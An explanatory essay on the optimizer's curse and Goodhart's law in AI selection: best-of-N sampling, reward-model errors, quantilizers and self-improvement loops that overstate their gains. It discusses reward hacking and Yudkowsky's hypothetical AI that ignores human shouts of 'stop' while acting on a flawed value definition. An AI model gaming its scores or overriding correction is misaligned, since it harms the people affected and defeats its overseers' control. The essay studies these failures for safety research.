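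A second scoring method can help even if it is less accurate than the first. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested Boltz-2 and AlphaFold 3, two AI systems that predict how proteins and molecules fit together, on 1,293 high-ranking AmpC molecules, of which 247 were active. Given one active and one inactive molecule, the docking score ranked the active one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 68% for Boltz-2 and 61% for AlphaFold 3. A molecule that scores well on two such methods is still more likely to be active than one that scores well on only one, as long as the methods don't tend to overrate the same molecules.

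## AI systems that search very large numbers of plans

A drug team can test its top-ranked molecules in the laboratory before relying on any of them. An AI system that ranks plans and carries out the best one may not get that chance. Some researchers who study the safety of advanced AI expect such a system to choose badly, for the following reasons:

1. The number of possible plans is enormous.
2. The system ranks them with a value model that is least reliable for plans unlike the ones it learned from.
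3. Its search reaches many of those unfamiliar plans.
4. Nothing lowers their estimates enough to allow for the larger errors.
5. The plan with the highest estimate will therefore tend to be an unfamiliar one that the model badly overestimates.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument in *Goodhart's Curse*. The name combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In his example, five actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have an error spread of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, with an error spread of $100. One of the bad actions gets the highest estimate about 90% of the time, so someone who always chooses the action with the highest estimate loses about $17 on average.

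Yudkowsky also lists conditions that would make a large search safe, such as very precise estimates or errors that the options mostly share. He adds that nobody had yet worked out the exact conditions for the curse.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate two problems that the argument combines. In the *regressional* form, selecting high scores also selects noise, as in the optimizer's curse, which they consider unavoidable with any inexact measure. In the *extremal* form, selecting high scores leads to options for which the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. The straight-line estimate that favored the maximum amount of fertilizer was also an extremal failure.

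According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), regressional problems tend to appear at low levels of optimization and extremal ones only at higher levels. A value model could therefore work well with a modest search and fail with a wider one.

### Can the system discount its own estimates?

A system could try to correct for the optimizer's curse by shrinking its estimates or avoiding plans whose value is uncertain. Yudkowsky replies that a wide search will also find plans that are overestimated because of mistakes in the prior or in the estimated error spreads. A plan wrongly classed as well understood keeps its inflated estimate.

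He illustrates this with an AI whose designers define human values by reference to human brains but make a mistake in the definition. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats people's objections as evidence about what they value, and its uncertainty keeps it from doing anything drastic. Later it scans a brain in detail and becomes certain that the definition, which still contains the mistake, implies it should give people heroin. It then ignores shouts of "stop" because they give it no new information about the definition.

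Yudkowsky expects that a permanent penalty for uncertainty, if large enough to cover every such mistake, might stop the AI from acting at all, or hinder it so much that its programmers would add exceptions for cases that seem safe.

### How far best-of-N can reach

The number of plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans. But few systems rate them all. Best-of-N, for example, rates only the N candidates that a language model generates.

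Best-of-N sampling limits how strange the chosen answer can be. An answer has to be among the N candidates to be chosen, so best-of-N can make it at most N times as likely as it is in a single try. If the model gives a certain answer once in a billion tries, best-of-512 returns it less than once in 1.9 million runs. It would take about 700 million candidates to have an even chance of seeing that answer at least once.

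Researchers often measure this limit with the *KL divergence*, a distance between two probability distributions that is zero when they are the same. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound on the distance between best-of-N and the original model:

log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, the bound is 0.2 for two candidates, 5.2 for 512 and 12.8 for a million. The true distance can be much smaller. In an example from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), it never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7, however large N is. This limit holds, for instance, when a model gives only two answers, each half the time, because always returning the better one only doubles that answer's probability.

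But a small distance does not guarantee a small error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) considers scores whose errors all lie within a range of width M. If d is the distance from the original model, the average overestimate can grow by at most M√(d/2). For best-of-N, this limit reaches M at about 19 candidates, and beyond that it rules out nothing. The logarithmic growth of the distance is therefore reassuring about extremely rare plans, but not about mistakes the model makes once in 200 answers.

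Wahi works through such a case exactly. A model gives five possible answers, with quality and scores between 0 and 1:

| How often the model gives the answer | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The scores are nearly right for the three common answers and far too high for the two rare ones. The formula for best-of-N then gives these results:

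| Number of candidates | Average true quality | Chance of returning the rarest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.68 | 4% |
| 64 | 0.35 | 27% |
| 512 | 0.12 | 92% |

Quality is highest at eight candidates and eventually falls to 0.10, although every answer came from the original model.

The overrated answer can also be common. In a second version, the model gives the worst answer half the time, and that answer gets the highest score. Average quality falls from 0.31 to 0.18 with only two candidates. Penalizing unfamiliar answers wouldn't help, because the overrated answer is the most familiar one.

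Selecting at every step of a long task also weakens the limit. An agent that picks the best of ten actions at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10²⁰ times as likely, so it can reach sequences that would almost never appear among complete plans generated at once.

### Penalizing unusual answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied pessimism to best-of-N. Their method has to measure how unusual each answer is, and it does this in four steps:

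1. A language model generates ordinary answers to a set of practice questions. Nobody has to grade them.
2. A small neural network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity as it reads those answers.
3. For a new answer, the size of the network's prediction error shows how much the answer differs from the ordinary ones.
4. The selection score is the reward model's score minus a multiple of that error.

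They tested the method with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, and between 1 and 512 candidates per question. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning problems). The network had practiced only on GSM8K questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | Reward model, at its best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 | Both, N = 512 |
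|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

With the reward model alone, accuracy rose and then fell on all three tests as N grew. On BigBench-Hard, the search eliminated nearly all the correct answers. The penalty prevented most of these losses. On GSM8K, the combined score also reached a higher peak accuracy than the reward model alone, 82.6% versus 79.3%.

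On the two harder tests, with 512 candidates, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward model's ratings. This was true even though the penalty alone picks the most ordinary answer and ignores quality.

In one example, the reward model ranked 1,000 answers to a word problem about laundry. The answer it ranked first was a long, step-by-step solution that reached the wrong number and didn't follow the required format. With the penalty, this solution fell to 996th. On another question, a short, correct answer rose from 976th to first.

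The penalty depends on the network predicting the reward model's activity well for ordinary answers and badly for unusual ones. Larger networks predicted this activity more accurately but led to slightly worse choices. Yu and colleagues think this is because the larger networks could also predict it for unusual answers.

The penalty applies to unusual insights as well as unusual mistakes, so it could rule out the best answer to a question that requires originality. The tests used one small model. Gui, Shao and colleagues rarely saw quality fall at large N with real reward models.

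### Systems that keep the changes that score best

Some AI systems try to improve themselves by rewriting their own instructions, tools or code. They test each rewrite on a small set of questions and keep it if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate how much such a system overstates its progress. When it tests K rewrites on new questions, the measured gain of the top-scoring one exceeds its true gain by an average of

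(1 − s²/σ²) × σ × κ, where σ² = s² + e²

Here s is the standard deviation of the rewrites' true effects, and e is the spread of the errors that differ between them. κ is the average of the highest of K draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.03 for four rewrites. The fraction s²/σ² equals α in the shrinkage formula. Errors that all the rewrites share are left out because they don't affect which one is chosen.

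Suppose the true effects of the rewrites vary by 3 percentage points, and the typical error in an estimate, e, is 5.6 points on a test of 16 questions. The highest-scoring of four rewrites then looks about 5.1 points better than it is. With 256 questions, e falls to 1.4 points and the overstatement to 0.6 points.

The overstatement among accepted rewrites is larger if most rewrites do harm. A rewrite that lowers accuracy by 5 points, measured with an error spread of 5 points, looks like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases its measured gain averages 2.6 points.

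The formula uses the same error spread for every rewrite in a round, but a rewrite that changes more answers has a noisier score. On 16 questions, a rewrite with no true effect has an error spread of about 5 points if it changes 4% of the answers and 11 points if it changes 20%. A system that keeps the top scorer will therefore tend to favor rewrites that change many answers over equally good ones that change few.

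Hu and Tang had open models from the Qwen family rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions by topic (TREC), sorting requests from bank customers (Banking77) and solving math problems (GSM8K). The models produced four rewrites per round for up to 20 rounds. They also measured accuracy on 600 questions not used in the selection. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but in the exploratory runs only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did.

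They then ran a larger study with a plan fixed in advance, covering four combinations of model and task. The system's own final score was 13 to 20 points above its true accuracy with 16 test questions, and 1 to 5 points above with 256. The larger test also led to better instructions for TREC, where the smaller Qwen model gained 24 points instead of 14 and the larger one gained 20 instead of 14. It made no clear difference on GSM8K, where no version gained more than about 3 points.

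Stricter rules for accepting rewrites might seem the obvious remedy. Hu and Tang compared several with the simple rule of keeping any rewrite that scores higher:

- A standard significance test at the 5% level lost 7 and 12 points of the gain on TREC for the two models.
- A shrinkage rule, with a prior from earlier pilot runs, ended about 2 points lower on average with 16 questions.
- Choosing the best rewrite on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half also ended about 2 points lower.

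The last two differences could be due to chance, but no rule reliably did better than the simple one. One possible reason is that the system uses the same questions in every round, so a version that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score, and the next rewrite has to beat it. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. It makes the simple rule stricter than it looks, although their experiments don't isolate its effect.

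They also tested GEPA, a widely used program that improves instructions by having a model reflect on its failures. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's scores suggested much larger gains than it had made:

| Task and starting point | Gain suggested by GEPA's scores | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| TREC, simple instruction | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77, simple instruction | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K, simple instruction | 6.2 | −0.9 |
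| TREC, its own best earlier version | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Banking77, its own best earlier version | 25.0 | 4.1 |

With 256 validation questions, the suggested gains were close to the true gains, but the true gains were no larger than with the smaller test. The smaller test used fewer questions per version, so GEPA could try about ten times as many versions for the same budget, which roughly made up for the noisier scores.

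Hu and Tang recommend measuring how much a system has improved by testing its first and current versions on questions that the system never uses for selection. Using 64 such questions removed the average bias, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Their largest model for writing instructions had 27 billion parameters, and they did not study systems that rewrite code or act over many steps.

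### Ordinary errors and enormous ones

Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, whereas *reinforcement learning from human feedback* trains a model to produce answers that a reward model rates highly. To limit the effect of errors in the reward model, developers usually penalize the trained model for moving too far from the original, as measured by the KL divergence.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely if the errors are long-tailed. Suppose a fraction 1/t² of the original model's answers scores above t, for every t above 1. About one in 10 billion answers then scores above 100,000, and those answers average 200,000. If the trained model gives such an answer once in 1,000 tries and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 200, but its distance from the original model is only about 0.015. If the scores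 followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 200 would require a distance of at least 20,000.

Since 999 answers in 1,000 are no different from before, the trained model's true quality barely changes while its score rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues also consider a search that accepts only answers above a threshold score. They prove that if the errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently longer tail, the average quality of the accepted answers returns to the original model's average as the threshold rises. For the same reason, when luck is long-tailed, surviving firms stop being more skilled than average as the bar for survival rises.

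The result reverses if the errors have short tails and are independent of true quality, and if quality has no upper limit. The average true quality of the best-scoring policy then grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty, although its score may still be too high.

Kwa and colleagues looked for long-tailed errors in two open reward models. They scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with Starling, the larger of the two, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Scores for 30,000 random strings of text were harder to classify. They then searched for text that would get an extreme score, but the highest score they found was only about 2.2, compared with a typical 0.3. A model that used this text 1% of the time would move 13 units away from the original model for a gain of less than 0.03. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably had short tails, but warn that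 future reward models may differ.

Kwa and colleagues suggest preventing this failure by limiting scores to a fixed range, which rules out long-tailed errors. But Wahi's five scores all lie between 0 and 1, and best-of-N still ends up with one of the worst answers. The proof for short-tailed errors assumes they are independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. Without independence, even bell-curve errors can lead best-of-N to bad answers, as they did in some of Gui and colleagues' simulations.

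### Picking at random from the best plans

A system can deliberately limit its search. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, which starts from a distribution of plans that people consider reasonably safe, such as the plans a person might choose. It ranks them by estimated value and picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the best 10%.

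MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the main guarantee, which is that the expected harm from picking among the top 10% of plans is at most ten times that of picking from the original distribution. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times, because each plan in that group becomes 100 times as likely and every other plan becomes impossible.

Suppose one in a million of a person's plans would cause $1 billion of damage that the value model leaves out. The expected damage from choosing as the person does is $1,000. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% has an expected damage of at most $100,000, even if the harmful plans have the highest estimates. In that case, a system that always picks the highest estimate would cause the full $1 billion of damage.

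Best-of-100 also makes any plan at most 100 times as likely, but among all methods with a given limit, the quantilizer picks plans with the highest average estimate. If estimates follow a bell curve, the average estimate in the top 1% is 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100.

Quantilizers still favor noisy options. In a very large pool made up of titotal's two kinds of charity, about 86% of the top tenth by estimate would be speculative charities, although the two kinds are equally good. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* argues more generally that mild optimization weakens the optimizer's curse but doesn't remove it.

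According to *When to use quantilization*, quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the value model may miss large harms but not large benefits. If it may miss both, quantilizing might discard ordinary plans whose unnoticed benefits had balanced the harms of others, so only copying the original distribution gives a guarantee. If the possible harms are small, the system might as well pick the plan with the highest estimate.

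Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. If a system picks from the top 1% at each of five steps, it can make a harmful sequence up to 100⁵, or 10 billion, times as likely. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions often have extremely good or bad expected results.

Safety researchers at Google DeepMind write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that limiting how strongly a system optimizes would restrict all its planning. They don't expect the benefit to justify the lost performance, and they doubt that developers would accept the loss. As an alternative, they describe training the system only on short-term outcomes. In one study they cite, combining this with human approval of each step prevented some multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets high scores without doing what its designers wanted.

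### Agents that aren't looking for a high rating

The argument assumes that the system tries to find the plan with the highest rating. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), Alex Turner questions whether capable agents have to work that way. He compares two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard at school, so fooling her would serve him just as well as working. The other wants to work hard, so although he may rate a few plans for the afternoon, he has no reason to look for one that would fool his own judgment.

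Turner argues that designers who build the first kind of agent create an unnecessary problem for themselves. The rating has to stay reliable for every misleading plan the agent could find, and the number of plans grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. He thinks agents can plan without this problem if they value the goal itself.

One reply is that training might not produce exactly the right values. For example, a child who comes to value difficulty instead of learning might take ever harder courses and get worse grades. Another reply is that considering only a few plans isn't safe in itself, because the process that suggests them may have errors.

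The size of the search still matters in Turner's account. An agent that compares three plans will sometimes pick one because it overestimated that plan's value, but it won't systematically seek out the largest overestimate among billions of plans.

### Disappointing plans and dangerous ones

The systems in these experiments meet only some of the argument's premises. Their scores are unreliable for some options, and most of the systems don't account for this, but none compares a vast number of plans. Yu and colleagues compared up to 512 answers to a question, and Hu and Tang's models tried at most 80 rewrites in a run. The damage in these cases came from errors that a modest search could find. An agent that selects at every step of a long task, or a model trained for a long time against one reward model, could find much rarer errors.

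Even when a system meets every premise, the results may be disappointing rather than harmful. GEPA's scores suggested a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, and the true gain of 19.2 was still useful. When the long-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues describe are independent of true quality, the selected answers are about as good as the original model's, so the search is wasted but does no further harm.

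An AI system will make a dangerous choice only if some plans within its reach would do great harm and its value model overrates those plans in particular. Yudkowsky's example assumes this by making the noisy actions the bad ones. There is some reason to expect it in practice, because most changes to something that already works make it worse. Most of Hu and Tang's rewrites after the first improvement were harmful.

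The harm may also come from something the designers left out of the goal. MIRI gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with a goal that doesn't include avoiding a crash. Its profit forecast could be exactly right, but the plan's true value would still be far below its estimate because the estimate doesn't count the crash. A more accurate profit forecast wouldn't reveal the omission.
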